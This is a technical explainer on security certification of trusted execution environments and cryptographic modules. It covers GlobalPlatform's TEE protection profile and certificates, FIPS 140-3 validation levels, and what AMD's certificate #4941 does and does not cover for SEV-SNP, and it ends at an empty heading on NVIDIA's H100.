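The "Debug" module is for TEEs that keep debugging functions available after sale. These functions can reveal nearly everything inside a chip, so the module adds their abuse as a threat and requires authentication to use them. A product without the module must keep debugging disabled.

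GlobalPlatform has since added other modules. Its *TEE Biometric System PP-Module*, first published in November 2020, covers the system that checks a user's fingerprint or face for apps. GlobalPlatform specifies the allowed combinations of modules in a separate overview.

### Why the authors wrote their own vulnerability requirement

The profile's assurance package is EAL2 plus AVA_TEE.2, a component that is not in the Common Criteria standard. The package is meant to ensure that TEEs resist an attacker with Enhanced-Basic attack potential. The profile places this level above the known attacks on ordinary phone operating systems and below the "High" level expected of secure elements, the tamper-resistant chips used in bank cards.

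Common Criteria offers Enhanced-Basic resistance through AVA_VAN.3, normally as part of EAL4. Lavatelli and Sibert gave two reasons for not using it. The rules for higher assurance levels become very complex when evaluators apply them to the design of a phone's main processor. AVA_VAN.3 also requires access to the implementation, including source code, which they thought might be difficult to obtain.

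The GlobalPlatform TEE profile requires EAL2, with its AVA_VAN.2 analysis, and adds AVA_TEE.2. The TEE has to resist the attacker assumed at EAL4, while the vendor only has to supply the documents required at EAL2. This made certification practical, but evaluators have to rule out harder attacks with less information about the product than EAL4 evaluators would have, so they are more likely to miss something.

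AVA_TEE.2 also has its own way of scoring attacks. The general Common Criteria method gives one score to the whole attack, from the first research to the theft of the data. The TEE profile scores two phases separately and adds them up:

1. In the identification phase, an attacker discovers a weakness and writes malicious software that uses it. The attacker can have any equipment and expertise, and can destroy any number of devices along the way.
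2. In the exploitation phase, somebody runs that software on a victim's device.

This suits phones, because the two phases often involve different people. One expert may spend months developing an attack that thousands of others then download. The profile describes four types of exploiting attacker. The main two are a remote attacker and a "basic device attacker", who has the phone in hand.

In the version presented in 2013, a total of 16 to 20 points meant resistance to a Basic attacker, 21 to 24 Enhanced-Basic, 25 to 30 Moderate, and 31 or more High. A TEE's rating depends on the easiest attack that works against it, so a TEE at Enhanced-Basic has to resist every attack that scores 20 or less. (These bands differ from those in the general method, where 24 points would already be High.)

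Lavatelli and Sibert illustrated the rule with two identification scores and two exploitation scores. Four points is the minimum for exploitation.

| | Easy to exploit: 4 points | Harder to exploit: 9 points |
|---|---|---|
| **Identification: 13 points** | 17, the TEE must resist | 22, out of scope |
| **Identification: 18 points** | 22, out of scope | 27, out of scope |

The attack in the bottom-left cell was difficult to discover, but anyone can now carry it out with minimal effort. It is probably more dangerous to phone users than the attack in the top-right cell, yet both score 22 and a TEE can pass with either. Separate scores for discovery and exploitation make it possible to identify attacks that are easy to repeat, but when the two are added, a high score for discovery can offset a low score for exploitation.

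AVA_TEE.2 also limits how far a vendor's national certificate is recognized abroad. ANSSI pointed out that, because the component comes from outside the Common Criteria standard, recognition under both the international agreement and SOG-IS stops at EAL2. A foreign government therefore has to accept only the AVA_VAN.2 result, which covers a Basic attacker, rather than the tougher AVA_TEE.2 result that the profile was designed to deliver.

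### Which physical attacks count?

The 2013 presentation limits threats to those that an attacker can carry out "by software means without damaging the device". This limit applies to exploitation, but physical attacks are allowed in the identification phase. Version 1.2.1 of the profile discusses both side channels and fault injection (disturbing a chip so that it makes mistakes).

The voltage attack from the previous section is outside this threat model if the attacker has to open every victim's phone and connect equipment to it. But the attacker could use the same equipment on a few phones of their own to extract the trusted operating system, find a bug in it and write an app that exploits the bug on other phones. That attack is in scope if its score is low enough. A side-channel attack that runs entirely in software, such as one that times the processor's caches from an Android app, should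 also be in scope on the same condition.

GlobalPlatform's scheme now includes physical testing. DPLS Lab, the Beijing laboratory that evaluated the Xuantie TEE, ran both software and hardware penetration tests. It scored attacks using version 1.8.1 of a GlobalPlatform guide that is marked confidential. Outsiders can read the profile's scoring rules but not the guide to applying them, so a buyer cannot work out exactly how much physical tampering a certified TEE must withstand.

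### GlobalPlatform's certificates

GlobalPlatform's *Security Certification* places TEEs at Enhanced, the upper of its two levels. The name is easy to misread, since for a TEE this level corresponds to Enhanced-Basic attack potential, which is two steps below High.

The certificate has tick boxes for "Certification type" and "Evaluation type". The certification type is full or, for a product with known remaining vulnerabilities, restricted. The evaluation type is full, delta or fast-track. A full evaluation covers the whole product, a delta evaluation concentrates on what has changed since an earlier one, and fast-track is a shortened procedure. A full certificate can therefore come from a delta evaluation, so a buyer needs to read both fields.

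"Product type" shows how much of a TEE the laboratory examined. The choices are a TEE in a finished device, a TEE on a chip, or a "partial scope" that covers hardware, software or both. Partial certificates date from 2021, when Global Security Mag's *GlobalPlatform Evolves TEE Security Certification to Simplify Creation of Secure Devices* reported that chip makers, component makers, operating system vendors and device manufacturers could now certify their parts separately. GlobalPlatform wanted to shorten the certification of finished devices, since a phone maker could start with parts that were already certified.

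The change makes commercial sense because different companies often make the chip and the trusted operating system, but isolation depends on both. An otherwise sound operating system may still fail to isolate if it configures the chip's memory controls wrongly. Separate certificates for the chip and the operating system are therefore weaker evidence than one certificate for the combination, unless someone has also evaluated how the two work together.

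### The Xuantie certificate

GlobalPlatform issued certificate GP-TEE-2024/01 on 4 April 2024 for the Xuantie TEE 1.0 on T-Head's TH1520, a chip whose processor cores use RISC-V, an open alternative to Arm's designs. Judging by its number, this was probably GlobalPlatform's first TEE certificate of the year. The certificate is marked "TEE on SoC" (system on chip), full certification and full evaluation. T-Head chose version 1.3 of the core profile, without any modules.

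The report identifies the product by a version or reference for the hardware, the start-up code in read-only memory, the bootloader, the trusted firmware and the trusted operating system, with a checksum for each. Any deviation, even a one-line correction to the trusted operating system, takes the product outside the evaluated configuration.

DPLS Lab did more than EAL2 would require. It reviewed the source code of the TEE's software, which a standard Common Criteria evaluation examines only from EAL4. Access to code was a concern in drafting the profile in 2013 but was evidently no obstacle here. The laboratory also ran a security test suite on the interface for trusted apps. It concluded that the TEE resists an attacker with Enhanced-Basic attack potential and that, for every weakness found, either the developer had corrected it or analysis had justified setting it aside. The requirement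 for this resistance is named AVA_VAN_AP.3 in the report, apparently version 1.3's new name for AVA_TEE.2.

The exclusions are at least as informative:

- **External memory.** The external memory module is out of scope, although the TEE needs it to work. The report is not quite consistent, since its description of the hardware includes "internal and external physical memories". Memory encryption is not among the evaluated functions.
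- **Factories.** T-Head's development and manufacturing sites are out of scope, along with the procedures there. T-Head sets the root key during manufacture, so the certificate provides no evidence that nobody copied the key at that point.
- **Trusted apps.** The product has none installed, so the laboratory did not examine any.
- **Compatibility.** T-Head declares that the TEE follows GlobalPlatform's programming interfaces, but the evaluation does not confirm this.

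The conditions put some of the remaining risk on users. GlobalPlatform's recommendations deprecated 2048-bit RSA keys from 1 January 2024, three months before it issued the certificate. The Xuantie TEE uses such keys to check the signatures on its firmware and on trusted apps. There was no known practical attack, and GlobalPlatform dealt with the discrepancy by telling users to make sure the algorithm suits their purposes. GlobalPlatform also recommends against using the product's three functions based on SHA-1, an outdated algorithm.

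None of this prevented a full certificate, so a product can evidently receive one despite some deviation from GlobalPlatform's recommendations and a list of obligations on the user. The certificate is valid only if those obligations are met, so a device maker that ignores the integration guide cannot rely on the certificate.

The certificate has no expiry date. It remains valid while GlobalPlatform lists that version on its website, and GlobalPlatform can revoke it at any time. The report leaves users to decide when the product needs another assessment. A saved copy of a GlobalPlatform certificate does not show whether it is still in force, so anyone who relies on one should check the current list.

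### Huawei's and Trustonic's certificates

Other companies had certified TEEs before T-Head. Trustonic obtained a certificate for its trusted operating system, Kinibi, in 2017. Global Security Mag reported that Alibaba, Huawei, Samsung and Watchdata also had certified products by the time of the 2021 change.

Huawei's iTrustee v5.0, by comparison, went through a national scheme. Kvassnes (2019), in *Certification Report Huawei iTrustee v5.0*, describes the target as a trusted operating system, which is only the software part of a TEE. It consists of a kernel, an agent that exchanges messages with Android, a framework that manages running tasks, and device drivers. Arm's trusted firmware and the chip lie underneath, outside the target. The product therefore relies on uncertified parts for the hardware isolation that makes it a TEE.

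| | Xuantie TEE 1.0 | iTrustee v5.0 |
|---|---|---|
| **Issuer** | GlobalPlatform | TÜV Rheinland Nederland, for the Dutch scheme |
| **Date** | April 2024 | December 2019 |
| **Parts covered** | Chip, start-up code, firmware, trusted operating system | Trusted operating system |
| **Profile** | Version 1.3, core only | No conformance stated |
| **Assurance** | AVA_VAN_AP.3 | EAL2 with AVA_TEE.2 |
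| **Look inside the code** | Source code review | Some reverse engineering |
| **Validity** | While GlobalPlatform lists it | Until 19 December 2024 |

The Dutch evaluators repeated all of Huawei's tests instead of a sample, because the tests were quick to run. They tested the software on one phone, the Mate 20 with its Kirin 980 chip, and found no exploitable vulnerabilities. They did not rate the strength of the cryptography. The certificate, based on their 2019 findings, has expired.

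A national EAL2 certificate includes checks on design documents, version control and delivery to customers. Under GlobalPlatform's scheme, evaluators concentrate on reading code and attacking the product, and do not assess the vendor's development procedures. GlobalPlatform's approach is probably better value for a buyer who mainly fears hackers. The national certificate gives more assurance against tampering before delivery, but only slightly more, because inspections of the development site start only at EAL3.

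### Does the profile fit a cloud server?

A film studio that relies on a phone's TEE doesn't trust the phone's owner, who might want to copy the film. The GlobalPlatform profile therefore deals with an attacker who owns the machine and controls its main operating system, as a cloud provider does.

A cloud operator is a much stronger attacker than a phone owner, who is likely to download a tool and try it. The operator has engineers, spare servers of the same model and as much time alone with the machine as it wants. The scoring system makes sense when an attack has to be easy to repeat on many phones, but on a server that holds a bank's records, one success may be enough, even if it takes a lot of work and money. Under the 2013 rules, a TEE can pass despite an attack that scores 13 points for identification and 9 for exploitation, though a cloud customer has no good reason to ignore that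 attack.

Physical access is the clearest mismatch between the profile and server TEEs. The profile's threat model assumes that exploitation happens through software, but a server's operator can leave a probe on the memory without damaging anything or attracting attention. The Xuantie certificate shows that a TEE can be certified with external memory outside the target of evaluation and without any claim of memory encryption, which server TEEs use against this kind of attack.

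The assumptions also place trust in the wrong people when the TEE is in a cloud server. Whoever builds the TEE into a device must follow the vendor's guidelines, and the staff who use it must understand and apply them. On a phone, these tasks fall mostly to the manufacturer. Large cloud companies often design their own servers and always configure them, so the profile would rely on the cloud company to set up the protection properly, even though the company is a potential attacker of its customer.

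The hypervisor presents another difficulty because it does far more than Android does on a phone. Android exchanges messages with the TEE through a narrow interface, whereas a server's hypervisor assigns memory to each confidential virtual machine and decides when it runs. The profile's requirement to isolate the TEE from the rest of the system applies in principle, but the profile's objectives do not cover a hypervisor that secretly rearranges a virtual machine's memory or interrupts it thousands of times a second to observe what it does.

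The profile also assumes that trusted apps are small and follow special programming rules. Confidential virtual machines, however, run existing software, most of which was not designed to defend against a malicious host. An operating system contains many places where it might read a shared value twice, and the host could change the value between reads.

Remote attestation, which cloud customers depend on, is also missing from the profile. None of the objectives that sec-certs extracted from version 1.2.1 of the profile concerns it, and the Xuantie TEE's evaluated functions do not include it.

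A vendor could still use the profile for a server chip, and its requirements on secure start-up, random numbers and firmware downgrades would be relevant. But the certificate would not cover most of what distinguishes a server TEE from a phone's. The profile's modular format would allow a server module to add this. The module would need to treat the operator as an attacker, cover attacks that probe memory, and require attestation and protection against a malicious hypervisor.

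GlobalPlatform does not appear to have published such a module. Its *TEE System Architecture v1.3* comes closest. It reviews the security issues that arise when one device hosts several TEEs, and includes a "future looking" discussion of how a trusted app could identify its caller on a device with a hypervisor. Both passages are background material and contain no requirements for evaluators to test.

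Two related schemes cover smaller devices. GlobalPlatform publishes SESIP (Security Evaluation Standard for IoT Platforms), a simplified method for evaluating the parts of connected devices such as smart meters and door locks. PSA Certified, which Arm founded with several evaluation laboratories, covers the security core of the chips in such devices. Certificates from either scheme can be useful for a small controller chip on a server's circuit board, but they were not designed to show whether a confidential virtual machine is safe from its host.

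## What does a FIPS 140-3 validation test?

A FIPS 140-3 validation tests a cryptographic module against a fixed list of requirements. The laboratory checks that the module computes approved algorithms correctly, handles its keys properly and stops working when it detects a fault. It doesn't score attacks as Common Criteria evaluators do.

### The standard and its parents

The US government published FIPS 140-1 in 1994 and FIPS 140-2 in 2001. The international standard ISO/IEC 19790 grew out of these, and FIPS 140-3 now adopts it. NIST's *Security Requirements for Cryptographic Modules* (2019), the official text of FIPS 140-3, is only a few pages long because it refers to ISO/IEC 19790:2012 for the requirements and ISO/IEC 24759:2017 for the tests. NIST publishes its changes to these standards in the SP 800-140 series. The most important change replaces the international list of approved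 algorithms with NIST's own.

ISO published a new edition of 19790 in 2025, according to the encyclopaedia article *ISO/IEC 19790*, but the CMVP's May 2025 manual still refers to the 2012 edition.

ISO/IEC 24759 turns each requirement into three parts, as NIST explains in its manual. An "assertion" quotes the requirement, "vendor evidence" lists what the vendor has to supply, and "test evidence" lists what the tester has to do. For example, if a module is required to erase keys, the vendor might have to list every key and explain how the module erases it. The tester might then trigger the erasure and check the result. This makes results fairly consistent between laboratories, but a weakness that no assertion covers can easily go unnoticed. According to the standard itself, a module can conform and still be insecure.

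### The boundary and the eleven areas

The requirements apply to whatever is inside the boundary the vendor chooses. They fall into eleven areas, and the laboratory gives each area its own level from 1 to 4. The table includes results for two AMD modules, one from the "Genoa" generation of EPYC server processors and one from the newer "Turin" generation.

| Area | What it concerns | Genoa | Turin |
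|---|---|---|---|
| **Module specification** | The boundary, versions, algorithms and modes | 1 | 1 |
| **Interfaces** | The paths for data, commands and status | 1 | 1 |
| **Roles, services and authentication** | Who may use which function, and how they prove it | 1 | 1 |
| **Software/firmware security** | How the module detects changes to its own code | 1 | 3 |
| **Operational environment** | The system on which the module's code runs | 1 | 1 |
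| **Physical security** | Resistance to opening and tampering | 1 | 1 |
| **Non-invasive security** | Leaks through side channels such as power consumption | N/A | N/A |
| **Sensitive parameter management** | How keys enter, leave, stay in and disappear from the module | 1 | 1 |
| **Self-tests** | Checks that the module runs on itself | 1 | 1 |
| **Life-cycle assurance** | Development, delivery, installation and disposal | 1 | 2 |
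| **Mitigation of other attacks** | Further defences that the vendor claims | N/A | N/A |

A module's overall level is the lowest level it receives in any applicable area, so the Turin module is at Level 1 despite reaching higher levels in two areas. Neither module claims any defence against side channels. NIST describes non-invasive security as the main addition in FIPS 140-3, but a buyer can't assume that a given module has it.

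### What each level adds

ISO/IEC 19790 sets out the levels as follows:

- **Level 1** is the baseline. The module has to use approved algorithms, test itself and manage its keys, but it need not check who is using it. Hardware needs only ordinary production-grade components.
- **Level 2** requires evidence of tampering, such as seals or coatings that show damage. Operators have to authenticate themselves for a role, such as administrator.
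- **Level 3** requires the module to identify the individual operator. If someone opens a cover, it has to erase its secret keys. Secret keys that people enter or take out by hand need extra protection, such as encryption or division into parts that different people hold. The vendor also has to deal with abnormal temperatures and voltages.
- **Level 4** requires a complete protective envelope, which detects penetration from any direction and triggers immediate erasure. Operators need more than one form of authentication, and the module needs protection against induced faults.

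A working group from government and industry designed the levels for settings ranging from a guarded facility to a completely unprotected location. A cloud customer who wants protection from the data centre's owner should probably treat the site as unprotected, and Level 1 offers very little in that setting. The Genoa module's physical security consists of a production-grade chip with a standard sealing coat.

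### Approved mode

A validation applies only while the module runs in its approved mode. Some modules have only this mode, but the Turin module has two and switches between them depending on which function the calling software requests. According to its security policy (AMD, 2025), software can read an indicator after each call, and a value of 2 means the last operation was approved.

Signing with SHA-1, for example, takes the module out of approved mode, and so does using the wrong interface. The coprocessor offers AES encryption through a high-level and a low-level interface, but only the high-level one is approved. Two programs could therefore encrypt the same data with AES on the same chip, but only the one using the high-level interface would be using validated cryptography.

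Some buyers don't use the approved mode. A sales engineer cited in 808bits' *FIPS 140-3 is not a security guarantee, and auditors know it* (2026) said that over 90% of customers who buy FIPS-capable hardware security modules (dedicated devices for storing keys) don't use that mode. The figure is second-hand and comes from one manufacturer, so it may be quite inaccurate.

### Self-tests, keys and zeroisation

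A module tests itself before it offers any service. It first checks its algorithms with known-answer tests, processing a fixed input and comparing the output with a stored result. It also checks its own code, for instance by comparing the code's fingerprint with one computed when the vendor built it. If a test fails, the module enters an error state and stops its output. It runs other tests under certain conditions, such as when it generates a new key pair.

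Self-tests can detect a broken circuit or a corrupted file, but not a design mistake that was already there when the vendor recorded the expected answers. They also add code that can have bugs. 808bits mentions that the self-tests caused a flaw in the FIPS version of the YubiKey, a small login device.

FIPS 140-3 calls keys and similar data "sensitive security parameters" (SSPs). Secret keys and passwords are "critical" parameters, which the module must keep secret and unaltered. Public keys are "public" parameters, which need protection only against alteration. The vendor lists every parameter, with its strength, origin, storage location and use.

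The vendor also explains how the module zeroises each parameter, which means destroying it so that nobody can recover it. At Level 1, this may depend on a manual procedure. Turning off the power is enough for the Genoa module, because it keeps its only key in volatile memory. The Turin module has a storage block for keys and several commands to erase them.

### Separate tests for algorithms

Before the CMVP accepts a module, the module's approved algorithms need certificates from the Cryptographic Algorithm Validation Program (CAVP). In CAVP testing, a NIST server supplies test inputs, the vendor's implementation processes them, and the server compares the results with the expected answers.

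The Genoa module has algorithm certificate A2884 for checking RSA signatures and for SHA2-384, which computes fingerprints of data. The certificate is evidence that the module implements both algorithms correctly. It doesn't cover where the keys come from, who can use them or whether the circuit leaks them, so an algorithm certificate alone isn't a FIPS 140-3 validation.

NIST also retires algorithms. According to its transition tables, FIPS 140-3 modules that used Triple-DES encryption in approved mode were due to lose their active status on 1 January 2024. Decrypting old data with Triple-DES remains acceptable.

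New algorithms take time to reach validated modules. Hurst (2026), in *When can regulated systems move to post-quantum cryptography?*, counted 854 FIPS 140-3 records by December 2026. Of these, 23 covered ML-KEM or ML-DSA, two of NIST's standards designed to resist quantum computers. The OpenSSL library shipped both in April 2025, but its module containing them did not get a certificate until November 2026.

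### Separate tests for randomness

Modules that generate keys need an entropy source, a component that produces unpredictable data, for example from electrical noise. NIST began issuing standalone certificates for entropy sources in April 2022.

For an entropy certificate, the vendor supplies:

- raw output from the source, for statistical tests;
- a report on how the source meets NIST's requirements;
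- a public document that tells module developers how to use it.

Two CMVP reviewers check the submission. The vendor can keep the certificate for its own modules or open it to other companies.

Turin's entropy source is certified (E173) as providing 128 bits of entropy in each 128-bit sample, the maximum possible and equivalent to 128 tosses of a fair coin. The module joins three samples into a 384-bit seed for a random number generator based on AES-256. Genoa's module has no entropy source because it doesn't generate any keys.

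NIST strongly recommends evaluating physical noise sources under several operating conditions and will require it after 31 December 2026 (*FIPS 140-3 IG and RFG Announcements*, 2026). The change is useful for TEEs because a dishonest operator may be able to alter a server's temperature or voltage.

### Types of module

The certificate gives the module's type, which is a first clue to where the boundary lies:

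- A **software** module is code that runs on a general-purpose operating system, such as OpenSSL's FIPS provider.
- A **firmware** module is code in a more restricted environment that its users cannot freely change.
- A **hardware** module has a physical boundary, and may include the firmware inside it.
- A **hybrid** module combines software or firmware with separate hardware that does some of the cryptography. Genoa's is a firmware-hybrid.

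A hardware module can also be "sub-chip", meaning it occupies only part of a chip. Turin's sub-chip module includes a small Arm processor, the cryptographic coprocessor, the random number hardware and a few other parts, but not the processor cores that run customers' software. Since February 2026, NIST has allowed several sub-chip modules to share a certificate under certain conditions. In August, it added guidance on what counts as a hybrid module.

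### Active, interim, historical and revoked

A new validation normally stays on the CMVP's active list for five years, and federal agencies can use the module in new and existing systems during that time.

In June 2024, the CMVP introduced interim validations, which last two years, to work through its queue faster. One example is NIST's *Certificate #4880* (2024), which covers the start-up code of Pluton, a Microsoft security processor inside AMD's Ryzen 6000 chips. The CMVP issued it on 14 November 2024 with a sunset date of 13 November 2026. A buyer who assumes every certificate lasts five years would miss the shorter term unless they read the sunset date or the caveat "Interim validation".

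A module becomes historical when it reaches its sunset date, when NIST retires an algorithm it uses in approved mode, or when it depends on another module that has become historical. Agencies may continue to use it after assessing the risk themselves. Historical status doesn't necessarily mean that anyone has found a flaw.

Revocation is much more serious. The CMVP can revoke a validation over a security flaw, false information or documentation mistakes that affect security. After revocation, agencies may not use the module, and nobody may cite the certificate as evidence of compliance.

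### The end of FIPS 140-2

In September 2026, all remaining FIPS 140-2 certificates became historical, including those that were less than five years old. NIST set 21 September as the last day on which agencies could choose these modules for new systems. (NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Transition Effort* lists the move itself under 22 September, while Ivezic (2026), in *FIPS 140-2 Sunset*, dates it to the 21st.)

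An agency can keep the FIPS 140-2 modules in an existing system and, according to NIST's transition page, can buy more of them for that system. A new system needs a module with an active FIPS 140-3 validation. The permission to buy more FIPS 140-2 modules is in some tension with the text of FIPS 140-3, which advises against using the historical list for procurement decisions at all.

Other bodies make their own rules about historical modules. The US Election Assistance Commission (EAC), which certifies voting systems, considers systems with historical modules case by case but rejects revoked modules outright, under its *Use of “Historical” FIPS modules* (2026). CIQ's *What the FIPS 140-2 sunset means for DoD contractors on Enterprise Linux* warns defence contractors that a historical certificate will invite questions from auditors. The warning seems reasonable, although CIQ has a Linux product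 to sell them.

The change did not alter the FIPS 140-2 modules themselves, so they were as secure on 23 September as on 20 September.

### Reading certificate #4941

AMD's Genoa processors support SEV-SNP. A buyer who searches the CMVP's list for "AMD" and "EPYC" could easily come across NIST's *Certificate #4941* (2025) and conclude that SEV-SNP has a FIPS validation. The certificate fits on one page:

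| Line | Entry | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| **Module name** | AMD ASP Cryptographic CoProcessor ("Genoa") | The module belongs to the AMD Secure Processor (ASP), the security processor inside the chip |
| **Standard** | FIPS 140-3 | The end of FIPS 140-2 does not affect it |
| **Status** | Active (in May 2026) | Agencies may use it in new systems |
| **Sunset date** | 14 January 2030 | This is a full five-year validation |
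| **Overall level** | 1 | The module meets the baseline requirements |
| **Caveat** | No assurance of the minimum security of externally loaded SSPs, or of SSPs established with them | The CMVP does not vouch for keys from outside |
| **Exceptions** | Non-invasive security and mitigation of other attacks: N/A | The module claims no side-channel protection |
| **Module type** | Firmware-hybrid | Firmware works together with hardware circuits |
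| **Embodiment** | Single chip | The module is inside one chip package |
| **Description** | Cryptographic algorithm support for the EPYC 9000 series | This is much vaguer than the module's actual job |
| **Tested configurations** | EPYC 9354, 9554, 9654, 9B14, 9R14, 9V74 and 9V84 | Other EPYC models are not listed |
| **Hardware and firmware versions** | 0000000DFIPS2001 for both | Other versions are not covered |
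| **Validation history** | 15 January 2025, initial, atsec | atsec tested it, and there were no updates by May 2026 |

To learn what the module does, a buyer has to read the security policy, because the certificate doesn't include this information. The policy is a public document that plays roughly the same role as the security target in Common Criteria. For Genoa, AMD (2025) supplied the contents, and the atsec laboratory put them into the required form.

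The boundary contains three components: a small piece of firmware called "fips_firmware", a circuit that performs RSA calculations and a circuit that computes SHA2-384. The processor that runs the firmware's non-cryptographic code is outside it.

The module does its work while the server starts:

1. The bootloader, which starts the security processor, loads the firmware into memory.
2. The module tests its RSA and SHA2-384 circuits and checks its own firmware.
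3. The bootloader gives it a database of keys, a signature and a public key.
4. The module checks the signature on the database.
5. If the signature is valid, the module removes itself from memory.

The module provides no cryptographic services except checking this signature and running its self-tests. It can't encrypt anything, create a signature or generate a random number. Once it has finished, it doesn't run again until the next restart.

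The caveat about externally loaded keys applies to the module's only key, the public key from the bootloader. The module can verify that the signature matches this key, but not that the key is AMD's. If an attacker could replace the key, the database and the signature together, the module would accept them. The bootloader, which is outside the boundary, has to prevent that.

### Is the module switched on?

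A server with one of the seven listed processors runs the validated module only if its manufacturer reserved extra space in the firmware and set a particular bit while producing the machine. Users can't turn the module on or off later.

The owner of a server can check the module's status by starting Linux and running the command `dmidecode -t 11` as administrator. "FipsStatus: PASS" means the module is present and has passed its tests, while "FAIL" or a blank means it is disabled or installed incorrectly. The output also includes the module version, which the owner should compare with the certificate.

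A cloud customer will usually have to ask the provider, because the same command run inside a virtual machine normally returns a hardware description supplied by the hypervisor, which a SEV-SNP user has reason to distrust.

### Does the certificate cover SEV-SNP?

SEV-SNP encrypts each virtual machine's memory, which requires a cipher such as AES. The Genoa module has no cipher, so memory encryption is outside the validation.

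SEV-SNP also keeps a table of which virtual machine owns each page of memory, so that the hypervisor can't alter or swap pages without being detected. The security policy doesn't mention this table. MiTAC Computing's *Security Center* (2025) describes a flaw, reported by researchers at ETH Zurich, that let a malicious hypervisor corrupt the table while the AMD Secure Processor was setting it up. AMD has released fixes. The Secure Processor also contains the validated module, but the Genoa validation does not cover the function that had the flaw.

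Signing an attestation report requires a private key. The Genoa module only verifies signatures and never holds a private key, so its validation cannot cover report signing.

Isolation between virtual machines depends on the processor cores and other hardware and firmware outside the boundary. The module normally finishes its work before the first virtual machine starts.

SEV-SNP users can reasonably take certificate #4941 as evidence that the signature check on the key database is implemented correctly. SEV-SNP may indirectly rely on this check, since the database is part of the security processor's secure start-up, but the certificate is not evidence that SEV-SNP itself works.

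The CMVP treats data protected by non-validated cryptography as plaintext, so an agency that has to encrypt data in memory with a validated module can't cite certificate #4941, however strong AMD's memory encryption may be. Encryption by software inside the virtual machine, such as disk or network encryption, needs its own validated module.

The Turin module comes closer to meeting SEV-SNP's needs, because it can encrypt with AES, create signatures and generate keys. But its services are general-purpose, such as "sign a message", and none is specific to SEV-SNP. If AMD's firmware used the module to sign attestation reports, the validation would cover the signature but not whether the report is true. The only service that measures memory contents is on the non-approved list, because it uses SHA-384 in a non-standard way.

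### "Validated", "compliant" and "contains a validated module"

Vendors use several phrases to describe FIPS 140-3 status, and the phrases differ in who vouches for the claim. For example, a company might sell a server with an EPYC 9654 processor and the Genoa module switched on at the factory.

| Claim | Who stands behind it | Can the company make it honestly? |
|---|---|---|
| **"FIPS 140-3 validated"** | The CMVP | Yes for the coprocessor module, no for the server, the processor or SEV-SNP |
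| **"Contains a FIPS 140-3 validated module"** | The CMVP for the module, the company for its correct installation | Yes, and it should give the certificate number |
| **"FIPS 140-3 compliant"** | The company alone | Only for cryptography that it believes meets the standard, and a buyer can't verify this from a certificate |

If the same company sells a server with an EPYC model that isn't among the seven and believes the module works identically there, it could perhaps call the module compliant, but it can't cite #4941 as a validation of that configuration. AMD's security policy lists no additional models based solely on the vendor's claim, and it states that the CMVP makes no statement about the module's correct operation in unlisted environments.

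The word "compliant" has no official standing for a federal buyer. Under FIPS 140-3, only modules that have gone through the CMVP count as conforming. The word may still be true, since a company can follow every requirement without applying for a certificate or while waiting for one.

Marketing often blurs the difference between a product and the validated module inside it. AMD includes "EPYC 9000 Series processors" in its "FIPS-certified portfolio" and ties the certifications to technologies such as the AMD Secure Processor. The certificates are real, but a reader could easily think that the CMVP has validated whole processors. The FIPS 140-3 logo can mislead in the same way, since a vendor may ask to use it for a product that contains someone else's validated module.

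The same problem is harder to see in software. CIQ notes that "FIPS mode enabled does not mean FIPS validated." A Linux system can restrict itself to approved algorithms while running a version of its cryptographic library that has no certificate.

A product may not even use the system's library. Hurst describes an application that has its own copy of OpenSSL built in by the manufacturer. If the customer installs a validated version on the host, the application keeps using its built-in copy. A claim that the host contains a validated module would then be true, even though the application that encrypts the customer's data doesn't use that module. To change this, the customer has to get a new build from the manufacturer.

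## Which server processors and GPUs are certified, and for what?

AMD and NVIDIA have FIPS 140-3 certificates for cryptographic modules in chips that support confidential computing, and Amazon probably has one too. AMD's certificates don't cover the isolation of a confidential virtual machine, and nothing so far indicates that NVIDIA's or Amazon's cover a whole TEE.

### The lists in late 2026

NIST keeps two public lists of modules whose vendors are seeking a FIPS certificate. The first covers modules in laboratory testing, and NIST describes it as a marketing service for vendors. To list a module, a vendor must have a contract with an accredited laboratory and have delivered the module and its documents. The CMVP has no detailed information about these modules, so an entry shows little more than that the vendor wants a certificate. A module moves to the second list when the laboratory submits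 its test report.

On 28 November 2026, the first list had 225 named modules and one whose name was withheld. The second list, which covers modules under review by NIST, had 174 named modules and eight with names withheld on 24 November. None of the named modules on either list has SGX, TDX or SEV in its name. The vendors may not have applied, their modules may be among the nine with withheld names, or their modules may already have been certified and so removed from the queue.

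In the table, "none displayed" refers only to these two lists.

| Product | FIPS certificate or pending module | Part covered |
|---|---|---|
| **AMD SEV-SNP, "Genoa"** | #4941, Level 1, January 2025 | A signature check at start-up |
| **AMD SEV-SNP, "Turin"** | Level 1 | A general-purpose cryptographic coprocessor |
| **Intel SGX and TDX** | None displayed | Not established |
| **Arm CCA** | None displayed | Not established |
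| **IBM Z and Secure Execution** | None displayed for the processor; two IBM hardware security modules in review | The separate security modules |
| **AWS Nitro** | One module at the finalization stage in June 2026; two in laboratories | Nitro card security engine; network encryption; storage encryption |
| **Huawei Kunpeng** | None displayed | Not established |
| **NVIDIA Hopper** | #5446 for the H100, Level 2, summer 2026 | Not established |
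| **NVIDIA Blackwell** | None displayed | Not established |
| **NVIDIA Vera** | One module in review until at least 6 November 2026 | Apparently the security controller |
| **AMD accelerators** | None displayed for AMD's GPUs | Not established |
| **Google accelerators** | None displayed for Google's AI chips | Not established |

A product without a certificate in the table may still have one, because NIST lists completed validations separately, and Common Criteria and GlobalPlatform have their own lists of certified products. It is not established whether any of these server TEEs holds a Common Criteria or GlobalPlatform certificate, so it would be wrong to call them uncertified.

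Nitro is Amazon's system of cards and software for running virtual machines. sec-certs' *AWS Nitro Card Security Engine SSMAE* traces one Nitro module through the review queue to "finalization" on 5 June 2026. The module was no longer on NIST's list in November, so Amazon has probably received the certificate. Judging by their names, the two Nitro modules still in laboratories encrypt network traffic and stored data. Certifying those functions wouldn't show that Nitro keeps other customers or Amazon's staff out of a customer's virtual machine.

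Several other entries are easy to mistake for server TEEs:

- IBM has a module called "4770-001 CCA" in review. CCA here is IBM's Common Cryptographic Architecture, a programming interface for its hardware security modules, and has nothing to do with Arm's CCA.
- Intel has modules in laboratory testing for its Arrow Lake, Lunar Lake, Panther Lake and Wildcat Lake processors. These are PC chips, while TDX is a feature of Intel's Xeon server processors.
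- Google's "Look-aside Cryptography and Compression Engine" accelerates encryption, not AI. Intel has a module of the same name in testing, so the two companies probably share the design.
- AMD's Versal, in a laboratory since August 2025, is a programmable chip and not one of its Instinct GPUs.

AMD also counts its Pensando network processors among its FIPS-certified products. A cloud server may contain half a dozen validated modules from different companies, none of which isolates virtual machines.

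### NVIDIA's H100 certificate

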